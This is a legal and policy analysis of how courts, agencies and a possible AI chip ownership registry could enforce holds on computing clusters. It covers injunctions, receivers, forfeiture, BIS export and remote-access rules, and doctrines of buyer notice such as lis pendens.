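# Registries of AI Chip Ownership and the Enforcement of Holds on Computing Clusters

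## AI chips, clusters and sales during an enforcement case

A registry of AI chip ownership is an official or agreed record of who holds which AI chips and of each transfer. Aircraft and ships have long had registries, and a ship's buyer can search the record for other people's claims before paying. The idea is much newer for AI chips, and people who have written about it have mostly focused on smuggling. But a registry might also help courts and agencies enforce holds they have placed on computing clusters.

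Suppose a regulator suspects a company of breaking the rules under which it obtained or runs a large computing cluster, and wants a hold on the machines until the case is finished. "Hold" is a working term here, not a legal one, for any order or rule that forbids moving, selling or using a cluster while an enforcement matter is open. The company still has the machines and may be looking for a buyer. A good-faith buyer, meaning someone who pays without knowing or having reason to know of another's claim, may take the machines free of the hold. Whether a public record could have warned that buyer, and whether the law would then treat the buyer as warned, depends partly on the hardware and how it is traded.

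### Accelerators, servers and clusters

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the calculations that AI models need. People in the trade mostly call it a GPU, for graphics processing unit. The usual example is Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, which normally comes in a server of eight. According to the manual, Nvidia's own version of that server also contains two conventional Intel processors, two terabytes of memory, disks and network cards. The server is 14 inches high and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. It weighs up to 130 kg but can still be moved.

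A cluster is many accelerators networked to work as one computer. The reference design in NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* has 128 servers with 1,024 accelerators in total, joined by 48 switches and about 2,000 cables, with separate machines for storage and management. At full load the servers alone would draw about 1.3 megawatts. According to NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*, the design consists of units of 32 servers, with up to four servers in a rack, and a customer who wants a bigger cluster adds more units.

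A cluster can be dismantled one unit at a time, just as it can be assembled. If someone unplugs half of the 128 servers and drives them away, every accelerator still works and each half can run as a smaller cluster, but the cluster of 1,024 accelerators no longer exists. A cluster is more an arrangement of objects than an object, so an order to keep it intact protects something different from an order not to sell any of its servers.

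### Who "holds" a cluster

As many as half a dozen parties may hold a given cluster in some sense. The owner has title, and with it the power to sell. A lessee has the machines for a term and must return them at the end. The building operator supplies the hall, power and cooling and controls the doors, but need not own any of the servers. NVIDIA describes this arrangement, in which a customer places its own hardware in a commercial data centre. A cloud tenant rents computing capacity over a network and may never see the machines. The end-user uses the chips, and may be the owner, the tenant or a customer of the tenant. A lender takes no part in running the cluster but holds a security interest in it, which is a right in the property if the borrower does not repay.

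In practice, different companies fill these roles. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents of computing power at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Epoch AI finds that both companies own very little of this hardware and instead rent from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. It also notes that Microsoft obtains some of its capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it to its own customers, so the firm running a model on a chip may have no contract with the firm that owns the chip.

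Ownership of a cluster can be divided. For example, developers or outside investors share ownership of some of xAI's data centres, often through a joint venture or a special purpose vehicle (a company that exists to hold one asset or project). Epoch AI adds that even a cluster that a technology company owns outright may serve as collateral for the company's debts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which analyses a database of such systems, warns that a cluster's location does not necessarily determine who uses its computing power, because many systems are available remotely.

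One company may be able to switch a cluster off, another to sell it, and a third to prevent its removal from the data centre. A hold order addressed to one of them may do little to stop the others.

### The trade in used servers

All of this matters mainly because clusters change owners before they are scrapped. On 17 July 2026 Compute Exchange, a firm that had until then brokered rented computing capacity, opened a marketplace for used and refurbished GPUs. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reports requests from start-ups, cloud providers and other businesses for hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs. A lot of 1,024 would not be unusual by that standard, though the range covers what buyers requested, not what they bought. A second marketplace opened a month later, run by Nodestream (2026), which says its existing brokerage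 desk had already closed $330 million in hardware deals.

Companies that trade in AI hardware advertise quick sales. On 26 May 2026, Edgevana's *GPU Hardware For Purchase* (2026) listed 400 pre-owned H100 servers, containing 3,200 accelerators in total, in a European warehouse and available two weeks after an order. It also listed 46 servers with the newer H200 chip for immediate shipment. For companies that want to sell hardware, exIT Technologies' *Sell Your Used NVIDIA GPUs For Top Dollar* promises a quote within two business days and help with removing the machines. Nodestream aims to take clients from browsing to a quote and deposit "in minutes, not weeks".

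All of this is advertising, and delivery can come well after a quick deposit. Large deals can still take weeks while the buyer checks the seller, finds the money and arranges transport. Edgevana asks for a quarter of the price as a deposit, half at a midpoint and the last quarter on delivery, so a sale may not have a single date, and a buyer could learn of an enforcement case after paying part of the price. Still, a sale takes roughly days or a few weeks, and an investigation can easily last longer.

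AI chips can be sold without being moved. Nodestream plans to offer, through 2027, GPUs that are already in data centre racks. If the buyer leaves them there, the servers keep running under a new owner, and an inspector who checked only their location would not notice the sale.

The dealer Nodestream requires buyers and sellers to pass checks on their business identity, money laundering, export controls and proof of funds, and it traces the hardware's provenance down to serial numbers. These checks are sensible precautions against fraud and smuggling, but a company under investigation could pass them all, since it may be a real business selling genuine servers that it owns. Nodestream's published list of checks does not include a search for orders against the goods. The buyer also may not know which company's conduct to ask about. Edgevana acts as seller of record and releases compliance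 documents only under a confidentiality agreement, so the company named on the contract may not be the one that used to run the machines.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro Computer, including its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, with conspiring to divert servers containing AI accelerators to China without export licences. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as their end-user. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

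Prosecutors allege that the group filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas to satisfy auditors. Before an inspection by the US Commerce Department, surveillance cameras recorded one defendant and a broker using a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and put them on the replicas and their boxes.

Ting-Wei Sun, the alleged "fixer", pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, the third man has not appeared in court, and Super Micro is not a defendant. The case has also had an effect in Congress, where a House committee advanced a bill within days of the charges to make chipmakers do more against smuggling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

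Prosecutors do not allege that any order covered the servers when they left, and they describe the intermediary as a participant in the scheme, not an innocent purchaser, so the case is not an example of a buyer defeating a hold. It is still relevant to registries because, if the allegations are right, the sales records named a company that did not keep the machines, and someone checking stickers against a list would have found the listed numbers on objects that were not those servers.

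### What the public knows about ownership

*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, April 2026) estimates how much AI computing power is owned by the largest cloud and technology companies, xAI, and Chinese customers as a group. Google held the most, about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the total. Chinese companies held just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

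Epoch AI's researchers estimate chipmakers' sales, largely from reported revenue, and divide the total among owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. They convert different chips into H100-equivalents by comparing peak speeds at low-precision arithmetic. A statistical model then gives a median and a range. Epoch AI acknowledges that it assigns ownership "informally", without strict legal or financial criteria, and that it does not track which countries the chips are in. It places a significant minority of the chips under "Other", which includes dozens of smaller cloud companies.

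The Epoch AI dataset is useful for studying industry trends, but it cannot serve as a registry. It has entries by owner, period, manufacturer and type of chip, but not for individual chips or servers. Because the estimates are based on manufacturers' sales, a later resale between companies would not appear in the underlying revenue figures. The margin of error is also large compared with any one cluster. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected a double count of around 1 million H100-equivalents, about 5% of its estimated world total and nearly a thousand times the size of a 1,024-chip cluster. Someone offered 64 second-hand servers could not tell from Epoch AI's published figures whether those servers were in dispute.

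### An example

An order usually binds the persons it names, and a later buyer is not one of them. The owner can find a buyer and close a sale within days or weeks. The buyer may not know about the case and may have had no obvious place to check for one.

In an invented example, a company, the Owner, has a cluster of 1,024 H100-class accelerators in 128 servers, the same size as Nvidia's reference design. The servers are in a hall that the Owner rents from a building operator. The Owner has pledged the whole cluster to a lender as security for a loan.

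On day 0 an agency opens a case against the Owner and wants the cluster kept intact. On day 10 the Owner sells 64 of the servers to Buyer A, a company in the same country. On day 20 Buyer A resells 32 of those to Buyer B, which is abroad. Neither buyer has heard of the case. Real sales of this size would probably take weeks, but in this example each takes one day.

| Day | Event | Servers (accelerators) held afterwards |
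|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agency opens its case | Owner 128 (1,024) |
| 10 | The Owner sells 64 servers to Buyer A | Owner 64 (512); Buyer A 64 (512) |
| 20 | Buyer A resells 32 servers to Buyer B, abroad | Owner 64 (512); Buyer A 32 (256); Buyer B 32 (256) |

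## Kinds of hold and whom each one binds

In the example, the agency has ten days before the Owner sells half of the cluster. The legal power it uses determines both what it can do in that time and the position of the two buyers. American law has roughly four kinds of hold. A court can order the Owner not to sell. The government can seize the servers and ask a court to order them forfeited. Export rules can restrict what anyone does with certain chips, whoever owns them. The Owner can also promise to keep the cluster together.

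### Orders against the owner

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, and a court can fine or jail a person who disobeys. A private claimant or a government agency can ask a US federal court for a preliminary injunction, which lasts while the case is pending. The applicant has to show that it will probably win and would suffer irreparable harm without the order, and the court weighs that harm against the harm to the other side and the public. A private applicant normally has to post security in case the order proves wrongful. In an emergency, a judge can grant a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side. This order lasts up to 14 days at first, so one made on day 0 would cover the sale to Buyer A on day 10 but would lapse before the resale on day 20 unless the judge extended it.

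An injunction binds people and does not attach to the servers. Rule 65(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits it to the parties, their officers, agents, employees and lawyers, and anyone else in "active concert or participation" with them. It binds them only if they have actual notice of the order, meaning that they know of it, however they learned. Constructive notice, which the law attributes to a buyer who could have searched a public record, is not enough.

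*Mercis B.V. v. The Individuals, Corporations, Limited Liability Companies, Partnerships* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, tested how far Rule 65 reaches outsiders. The owner of the Miffy trademarks sued 147 sellers on Alibaba's shopping platform, and a temporary order required Alibaba, which was not a defendant, to freeze the sellers' accounts. Alibaba objected that the order could not bind it. The judge explained that the rule covers an outsider who helps a defendant break the order after it is issued, and that helping with the original wrong does not count. Alibaba had frozen the accounts, so it had not helped anyone break the order. If it had released the money, the judge added, the order might well have bound it as an aider and abettor.

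The building operator in the example is in much the same position as Alibaba. If it knows of an order against the Owner and still opens the loading dock for the movers, it risks contempt. Buyer A does not know of the order, so it is not knowingly helping anyone to break it. A buyer who does know is at greater legal risk. In *Golden State Bottling Co. v. NLRB* (1973), the Supreme Court upheld a labour board order against a company that had bought a bottling business knowing that the seller had not remedied an unfair labour practice. That company took over a whole business, though, and the argument for binding someone who buys 64 used servers is weaker.

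Federal courts also generally cannot freeze assets before judgment just to make sure that a defendant can pay damages later, as the Supreme Court held in *Grupo Mexicano de Desarrollo v. Alliance Bond Fund* (1999). The Illinois court lifted the Miffy freeze for every defendant because the claimant's only remaining ground for it was to secure statutory damages. The court noted an exception to the rule for equitable remedies, such as making a defendant hand over its profits.

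*Grupo Mexicano* may prevent an agency from obtaining a freeze if the agency can only win a fine, because the freeze would secure a future payment. The decision is less of an obstacle if a statute lets the agency ask for an order about the cluster itself, for example to stop a forbidden use.

Private claimants have found a partial way around the decision in cases about stolen cryptocurrency. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Pig-Butchering, Crypto, and Preliminary Injunctions* explains that courts treat tokens as specific, traceable property, and that victims who claim the tokens themselves can often get them frozen. A server with a serial number is also specific and traceable, at least if nobody swaps the label. But the victims in these cases argue that the property is rightfully theirs. A regulator usually could not make that argument, though a dealer whom the Owner had cheated out of its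 servers could.

Other countries are readier to freeze assets. An English court can grant a freezing order, or Mareva injunction, to support an ordinary claim for money if the claimant has a good arguable case and there is a real risk that the defendant will move its assets out of reach. The order gives the claimant no property right in the assets, so it too does little against a buyer who has not heard of it. In Germany, sections 135 and 136 of the Civil Code make a sale in breach of a court's ban ineffective against the person the ban protects, but they also extend the ordinary protection of good-faith buyers to such sales.

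### Receivers

A court that does not trust an owner to obey can appoint a receiver to run a business or look after property during the case. The leading recent example began with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign takeovers for security risks. Freshfields' *Jupiter Out of Orbit* (2026) describes the case as the first lawsuit to enforce a presidential order to sell a company.

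Suirui, a Chinese-owned company, bought Jupiter Systems in 2020 without notifying CFIUS. Jupiter is an American supplier of display-wall equipment whose customers include defence and intelligence agencies. President Trump ordered Suirui to sell its stake in July 2025, Suirui missed the deadlines, and the Justice Department sued in February 2026. On 26 May the court put a receiver in charge of Jupiter. It rejected monitoring, reporting duties and more time because each would have left Suirui in control. It did not require proof that Suirui had misused Jupiter's technology, since the risk came from Suirui's control of the company. Suirui still owns its stake but no longer runs Jupiter. Its appeal was pending at the start of July.

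A receiver over the Owner in the example would decide whether to sign any contract of sale. Courts treat property in a receiver's charge as in their own custody, so a sale without the receiver's approval will usually give the buyer no rights that the court must recognize. If some of the servers are elsewhere in the country, 28 U.S.C. § 754 requires the receiver to file copies of the complaint and the appointment order in every federal district where there is property, within ten days of appointment. The receiver loses control of the property in any district where they miss this deadline.

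But receivership is slow and expensive. Jupiter's receiver was appointed about ten months after the presidential order and more than three months after the lawsuit. In June the receiver reported that Jupiter would probably run out of cash by mid-July. A court is unlikely to put a working data centre into receivership on day 0, before the Owner has defied anyone.

### Orders against the machines

In a civil forfeiture the government sues the property itself, so these cases have names like *United States v. A Parcel of Land*. Only the government can bring one, and only for offences where Congress has authorised forfeiture. These include smuggling but might not include a breach of some licensing condition. The owner need not be convicted of anything. Agents usually begin by seizing the property under a warrant. If someone who claims the property then objects, the government has 90 days to file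 its case or start a criminal one. To win, the government must show that the property is probably connected to the offence.

A warrant works well for boxes in a warehouse, but the cluster in the example is harder to carry away. Its servers alone weigh up to about 17 tonnes, and removing them would break up the cluster. An order under 18 U.S.C. § 983(j) suits a cluster better because the servers could stay in their racks. Under that statute, a court can order people to preserve property that is subject to civil forfeiture, and it can appoint a custodian. Before the government files its forfeiture case, such an order normally requires a hearing and lasts no more than 90 days, although a judge can grant a 14-day emergency order without notice.

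Forfeiture is also retroactive, because under 18 U.S.C. § 981(f) the government's title dates from the offence, not from the judgment. Suppose the Owner committed a forfeitable offence with the servers a month before day 0. If the government eventually wins, the 64 servers already belonged to the United States when Buyer A paid for them on day 10, so the Owner had no title to sell. This is true even if no agent had touched the machines and no court had made any order by then.

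The Supreme Court decided in 1993, in a case about a house bought with drug money, that a person who acquires property after the offence can still defend it as an innocent owner. Under a law Congress has passed since, a later buyer must prove that it paid value and that it neither knew nor had reasonable cause to believe that the property was subject to forfeiture. Buyer A in the example would probably succeed, because it could not easily have found out about the case.

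The defence does not apply to forfeitures under several statutes that Congress excluded, including a 1917 law, now 22 U.S.C. § 401, that allows officers to seize goods leaving the country illegally. An innocent buyer whose servers are forfeited under that law may have to ask the government to return them at its discretion.

The government has already seized AI chips. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that investigators in Operation Gatekeeper, a smuggling case in Texas, had seized Nvidia hardware and cash worth more than $50 million combined. The case was against alleged smugglers, so it offers little evidence of how a court would treat a running cluster or an innocent buyer.

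Forfeiture is harder to enforce once servers are abroad. US courts can hear a forfeiture case about property in another country, but US marshals cannot seize it there. The United States would need help from the government of the country where Buyer B keeps its servers.

### Restrictions that follow the chips

Some export rules come closer to a hold on the chips themselves, because they apply to whoever has them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, forbids anyone to buy, store, use, sell, transport, finance or service an item covered by its regulations while knowing that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. Export lawyers call this General Prohibition Ten. A BIS provision about Libya, *Activities involving items that may have been illegally exported or reexported*, restates the prohibition and expressly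 includes non-American third parties. The prohibition applies without a court order and regardless of who owns the item.

The prohibition depends on knowledge, which in export law includes being aware of a high probability. A buyer who suspects nothing does not breach it by buying. But the list of forbidden acts includes using and selling, and a buyer can learn of the violation later. From then on, running the servers is a problem, and so is getting rid of them. The way out is to ask for permission, and BIS allows parties who disclose a violation to request it. In effect the hold begins on the day the buyer finds out. (BIS has used this before with aircraft, by publishing a list of individual planes so that anyone who serviced them would know.)

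General Prohibition Ten applies only to violations of the export rules that have some connection with the item, so it is of limited use to an agency that is not enforcing export law. If the Owner is under investigation for breaking a domestic safety rule about training AI models, for example, dealing in its servers does not breach the prohibition.

A denial order targets a named person. BIS can use one to suspend that person's licences, restrict exports to and by that person, and restrict other people's dealings that may benefit that person. Anyone who wants to deal with the person can ask for permission. In urgent cases BIS can issue a temporary order without a hearing, normally for up to 180 days. It publishes these orders in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

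A denial order is therefore easy to look up by name, but it may not stop a domestic sale. The standard terms forbid others to acquire from the denied person anything that has been exported from the United States. For goods still inside the country, they forbid only purchases by someone who knows or has reason to know that the goods will be exported. If BIS had put the Owner under such an order, Buyer A could still buy servers for its own hall in Ohio, unless it already had a plan to export them to Buyer B.

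### The remote-access rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 BIS brought into force *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which restricts who rents advanced chips as well as where they go. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once while BIS collects comments. Its main addition is section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations. A supplier now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these countries. Both groups are here called "covered companies".

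The threshold is more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's peak rate of arithmetic multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on, and the aggregate is the sum over all the chips. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,832 (1,979 × 8). A guide published by the National Law Review (2026) gives the same figure and calculates that 758 H100s exceed the threshold. Four racks of Nvidia's newer GB300 systems are also enough.

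At 15,832 TPP per accelerator, the cluster in the example comes out as follows:

| Part of the cluster | Servers | Accelerators | Aggregate TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole cluster | 128 | 1,024 | 16,211,968 |
| The fewest servers above the threshold | 95 | 760 | 12,032,320 |
| One server fewer | 94 | 752 | 11,905,664 |
| One half | 64 | 512 | 8,105,984 |
| Buyer B's share | 32 | 256 | 4,052,992 |

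Suppose the Owner's hall is in Frankfurt and a Chinese company rents the whole cluster. At 16.2 million TPP, this service needs a licence. If the Owner sells half the cluster and the buyer moves its servers to another city, each half has only 8.1 million TPP, and neither on its own needs a licence under section 744.24. Selling 34 servers would be enough to bring the Owner below the threshold. The threshold counts access by covered companies, not the size of the cluster, so a Chinese customer that rented 700 of the 1,024 H100s would not trigger it either. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds it unclear whether operators must add up the access of separate covered customers.

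BIS partly anticipated splitting. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The links can be digital or physical. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) refers to sites that operate as a single pooled resource. Such sites can be far apart. Lagonsin's *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (2026) reports on a commercial system that joins two data centres 83 kilometres apart and presents them to customers as one cluster. If the buyer's half were linked to the Owner's in this way, the total would again be 16.2 million.

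The threshold refers to access through a data centre, not through one owner's machines. If the buyer leaves its 64 servers in the Frankfurt hall after the sale and the Chinese company keeps renting both halves, the service may well still need a licence, even though two companies now own the hardware.

The rule applies to whoever possesses the chips, including someone who took no part in the original export, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note. When a foreign data centre starts to supply covered companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)" that needs a licence, even if the servers stay in the same racks under the same operator. A new customer can therefore make chips that are already installed subject to a licence requirement (National Law Review, 2026). BIS can also notify a particular company that it needs a licence to send specified items to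 certain persons or destinations. This is close to an individual hold, but it covers only exports and transfers.

Data centres that were already supplying covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue, and applying by then is not enough. Under the rule, those without a licence "face future export restrictions". The deadline applies to existing services that provide a "significant volume" of computing power, a term the rule does not define. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) suggests that BIS probably means the 12 million threshold.

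The duty to warn is the most interesting part for a registry. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the chips abroad without a licence must now tell the recipient that using them to supply covered companies above the threshold needs BIS's authorisation, that whoever makes that change of use must obtain it, and that the same party must follow BIS's guidance on knowing its customers (Legal 500, *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips*, 2026). Whoever sends the chips must keep a record of the warning, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the warning must be in writing.

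This produces a chain of notices from seller to buyer, somewhat like a registry. But each notice describes a general rule, so the buyer cannot learn from it whether anyone is investigating the seller or whether a court has made an order about these particular servers. Only the parties keep the notices, so a later buyer cannot search them. Suppliers must also find out something about the data centre's customers, and this rule is stricter. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), if the data centre cannot or will not give enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt.

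The National Law Review guide explains that section 744.24 does not cover computing power rented from data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported those chips and a "transfer (in-country)" means a transfer within a foreign country. A sale between two American companies for domestic use would not require the warning either. It is also uncertain whether BIS has the authority for the whole rule. WilmerHale point out that BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, and that Congress has not passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given BIS power over remote access.

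The rule may also have widened General Prohibition Ten. BIS now maintains that an older provision, section 744.23, always required a licence for exports on behalf of a covered company, including a company that would rent more than half of a data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster call BIS's statements about past arrangements contestable. If BIS is right, some servers now running in South-East Asia got there through violations that their owners did not recognise. A dealer who knows their history would then risk committing a violation by buying or reselling them. No one seems to have tested this in court.

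### Promises not to sell

A voluntary hold may be the quickest kind. A company under investigation can agree to leave its cluster intact, often in exchange for permission to keep using it. Freshfields write that CFIUS prefers voluntary sales because they are usually faster and protect the value of the business. Private parties use similar terms. Katten recommend that data centre contracts forbid resale and use by covered companies and include rights to audit, suspend and terminate. They also recommend that lenders treat export violations as a possible default.

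Such a hold comes from contract law and binds those who signed. If the Owner breaks its promise, the other side can claim damages or, if it acts in time, ask a court for an injunction, but the sale itself normally stands. In the United States, under section 9-401 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a borrower's promise not to sell the collateral does not stop a sale from taking effect. The lender's security interest is a separate right and can survive the sale, but the promise does not. A chipmaker cannot solve this problem with its patents, because the Supreme Court held in *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017) that a company that sells a patented product cannot use patent law to restrict what later owners do with it.

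A promise from the building operator could be more useful in practice than one from the Owner. The operator could agree with the agency and the Owner not to release any servers without the agency's consent. The agreement would still not bind Buyer A, but Buyer A would have trouble collecting its servers and would probably ask why. The agreement would not help if the servers were sold in place, because they would not need to leave the building.

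### What reaches Buyer A and Buyer B

In this version of the example, the hall and Buyer A are in the United States, and the agency has its hold by day 5. Neither buyer has heard of the case when it pays.

| Hold | Buyer A | Buyer B, abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction or freeze against the Owner | Not bound | Not bound |
| Receiver in control of the Owner | The receiver can refuse delivery or try to recover the servers | The same, but recovery abroad depends on foreign courts |
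| Seizure by day 5 | Gets no servers | Has nothing to buy |
| Forfeiture case after the sale | May lose the servers unless it proves that it is an innocent owner | The same, but the US needs foreign help to collect them |
| General Prohibition Ten | Restricted once it knows of an export violation involving the servers | The same |
| Denial order against the Owner | Free to buy for use at home, under the standard terms | Not bound merely by buying from Buyer A |
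| Remote-access rule | Not covered at home, but must warn Buyer B if it exports without a licence | Covered, but 32 servers alone are under the threshold |
| Promise by the Owner | Not bound | Not bound |

Buyer B's position can depend on where it is based. The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips, in any quantity, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. If Buyer B is a Malaysian company, Buyer A has to apply to BIS before the servers leave, so BIS can stop the resale. Buyer A would usually not have to apply if Buyer B were a German company.

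Without a registry, a hold reliably binds an innocent buyer only if it puts an officer or a receiver in charge of the machines before the sale. Forfeiture can reach the buyer after the sale, but an innocent buyer often has a defence. General Prohibition Ten can restrict even a careful buyer. If the case concerns an export violation involving these servers and Buyer A learns of it on day 11, Buyer A may not use the 64 servers it owns, and it would commit its own violation by selling 32 of them to Buyer B on day 20.

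## When a later buyer counts as having notice

Buyer A escaped most of the holds described above because it had not heard of the case. But the law can also treat buyers as knowing things they never learned. Lawyers use the word "notice" to cover both actual knowledge and knowledge the law attributes to a buyer. A registry of AI chips would affect innocent buyers only if it gave them the kind of notice that a hold requires.

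### Actual, inquiry and constructive notice

A buyer that knows of a claim has actual notice of it, and a buyer can know of a claim through the people who act for it. If the agency emails its order to Buyer A's purchasing manager on day 8 and she reads it, Buyer A has actual notice when it pays on day 10. In a case that reached the Supreme Court of Rhode Island (1946), the trial court had undone a sale because the buyer's agents knew of an injunction.

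A buyer has inquiry notice when it knows facts that would make a sensible person ask questions, and does not ask. Suppose the Owner offers its 64 servers at half the market price, wants the money within two days and will not let Buyer A speak to the building operator. Buyer A does not know about the enforcement case, but a court might well decide that it should have asked questions, and treat it as knowing what it would have found out.

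Constructive notice comes from a public record that the buyer could have searched. Suppose a statute created a chip registry whose entries bind buyers, and the agency entered the serial numbers of the Owner's servers on day 5. Buyer A would have constructive notice on day 10 even if it had never heard of the registry.

The agency needs emails, prices or testimony about this particular buyer to show actual or inquiry notice, but it needs only the entry and the statute to show constructive notice.

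American sales law relies mostly on what the particular buyer knew. The Uniform Commercial Code is a model law that the states have adopted with small variations. Under New York's version of the definition, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1-202* (2014), a person has notice of a fact if they know it, have received a notification of it, or have reason to know it from other facts they know. The definition does not include unread public records, though lenders' filings do affect buyers under separate rules about security interests. The notification rule could help an agency that can guess where servers will go, since a letter delivered to a dealer's office can count even if nobody opens it.

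### What a good-faith buyer gets

The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2-403*, that state's text of the Code's main rule, gives a buyer of goods the title that the seller had or had power to transfer. A thief has no title, so someone who buys servers from a thief gets none, however honest and careful the buyer was, and the true owner can take the servers back.

By contrast, a swindler who orders servers from a dealer, pays with a bad cheque and takes delivery gets "voidable" title, which is valid until the dealer cancels the sale. If the swindler resells the servers before then to someone who pays for them in good faith, that buyer gets good title and the dealer can pursue only the swindler. This rule applies even if the dealer was mistaken about who its customer was, or if the fraud counts as theft in criminal law.

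The usual justification is that the dealer, unlike a victim of theft, chose to hand over the goods and could have waited for the cheque to clear. One of two innocent people has to bear the loss, so the law puts it on the one who had a better chance of preventing it. Countries differ on whether an innocent buyer is protected when the fraudster lied about his identity. In *Shogun Finance Ltd v Hudson*, a 2003 English case reported in the Law Gazette, a fraudster used a stolen driving licence to get a car on credit. The House of Lords held that he could not pass title to an innocent buyer, whereas the American rule expressly allows title to pass even if the seller was deceived about the fraudster's identity.

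Section 2-403 also protects customers of merchants. If the Owner leaves servers for repair with a firm that also sells servers, and the firm wrongly sells them to an ordinary customer, the customer gets whatever rights the Owner had.

The Owner in the example acquired the servers without theft or fraud and has full title to them, even if an injunction forbids it to sell them. Buyer A therefore gets good title under the basic rule and hardly needs the special protection for good-faith buyers. Buyer A would need that protection if someone else had a right in the servers themselves, such as a lien (a claim on property as security for a debt), because the Owner could then sell only title subject to that right.

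### Lis pendens

Land law has long used "lis pendens" to warn buyers about lawsuits. The term is Latin for "pending suit" and now usually means a recorded notice of one.

Suppose a company sues the owner of a data centre building, claiming that it had already bought the building, and then records a notice in the county's land records. In Florida, the notice must name the parties and the court, give the date or number of the case, describe the property and state what the claimant wants done with it (Florida Senate, *Lis pendens*, 2023).

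The owner may still sell the building. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Western District of North Carolina explained that such a notice is not an injunction and does not itself forbid transfers. But a buyer takes the building subject to the result of the suit. The buyer keeps it if the claimant loses but can lose it if the claimant wins, even if the buyer was never a party to the suit and did not search the records. NVAR's *FIVE FAQ's Regarding a "Lis Pendens"* (2014), by a Virginia estate agents' association, compares a buyer who goes ahead with the purchase to someone who touches a hot stove after a warning.

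Originally, a lawsuit counted as notice to the whole world without being recorded, which was hard on buyers who had no practical way to find out about it. Many legislatures therefore required a suit to be recorded before it counted as notice. They differ on whether an unrecorded suit can bind a buyer who knows about it. NVAR advises that it can in Virginia, but in many Florida cases a buyer who pays value takes the property free of the claim despite knowing about the suit.

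The claimant must normally be seeking a right in the property, because the buyer is bound by the court's decision about that right. A judgment that a building's owner owes $10 million does not decide who owns the building. The Supreme Court of Virginia (1967) held that the state's statute did not apply to a suit for a personal judgment against the defendant. *Lis Pendens in Cases for Money Damages*, by the Oregon law firm Markowitz Herbold, describes a 1998 case in which a court struck out a notice because the board hearing the claim could award only money.

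Quebec's land registry has a similar limit. Its guidance, the Direction générale du registre foncier's *Avis de préinscription* (2022), allows advance notice of a suit over a right in land but not of a Mareva-type order, which freezes assets. So an agency seeking a fine, or a freeze to ensure the fine is paid, would have nothing to record even if the cluster were land. Forfeiture is different because the government claims title to the property, and US prosecutors record notices against houses they are trying to forfeit.

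### Goods in ordinary commerce

Computing clusters are goods rather than land, and American courts have long hesitated to apply lis pendens to goods. The classic explanation is in the U.S. Supreme Court's 1877 decision in *County of Warren v. Marcy*. Opponents of a county's plan to issue railway bonds had sued to stop it and obtained an injunction. The trial court lifted the injunction and later dismissed the case, but a higher court reversed the dismissal two years later. By then, investors had bought bonds without knowing about the suit.

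The Supreme Court made the county pay, with three justices dissenting. It said that buyers of property generally take the risk of a pending suit, but that this rule does not cover negotiable securities or "articles of ordinary commerce" sold in the usual way. It relied on an 1817 opinion by James Kent, a New York judge, who doubted that the rule should apply to sales of horses, cattle or grain. Trade would suffer if every buyer had to investigate the history of what it bought. The Court rejected the objection that defendants could then escape a lawsuit by selling the property, because the claimant can ask for an injunction.

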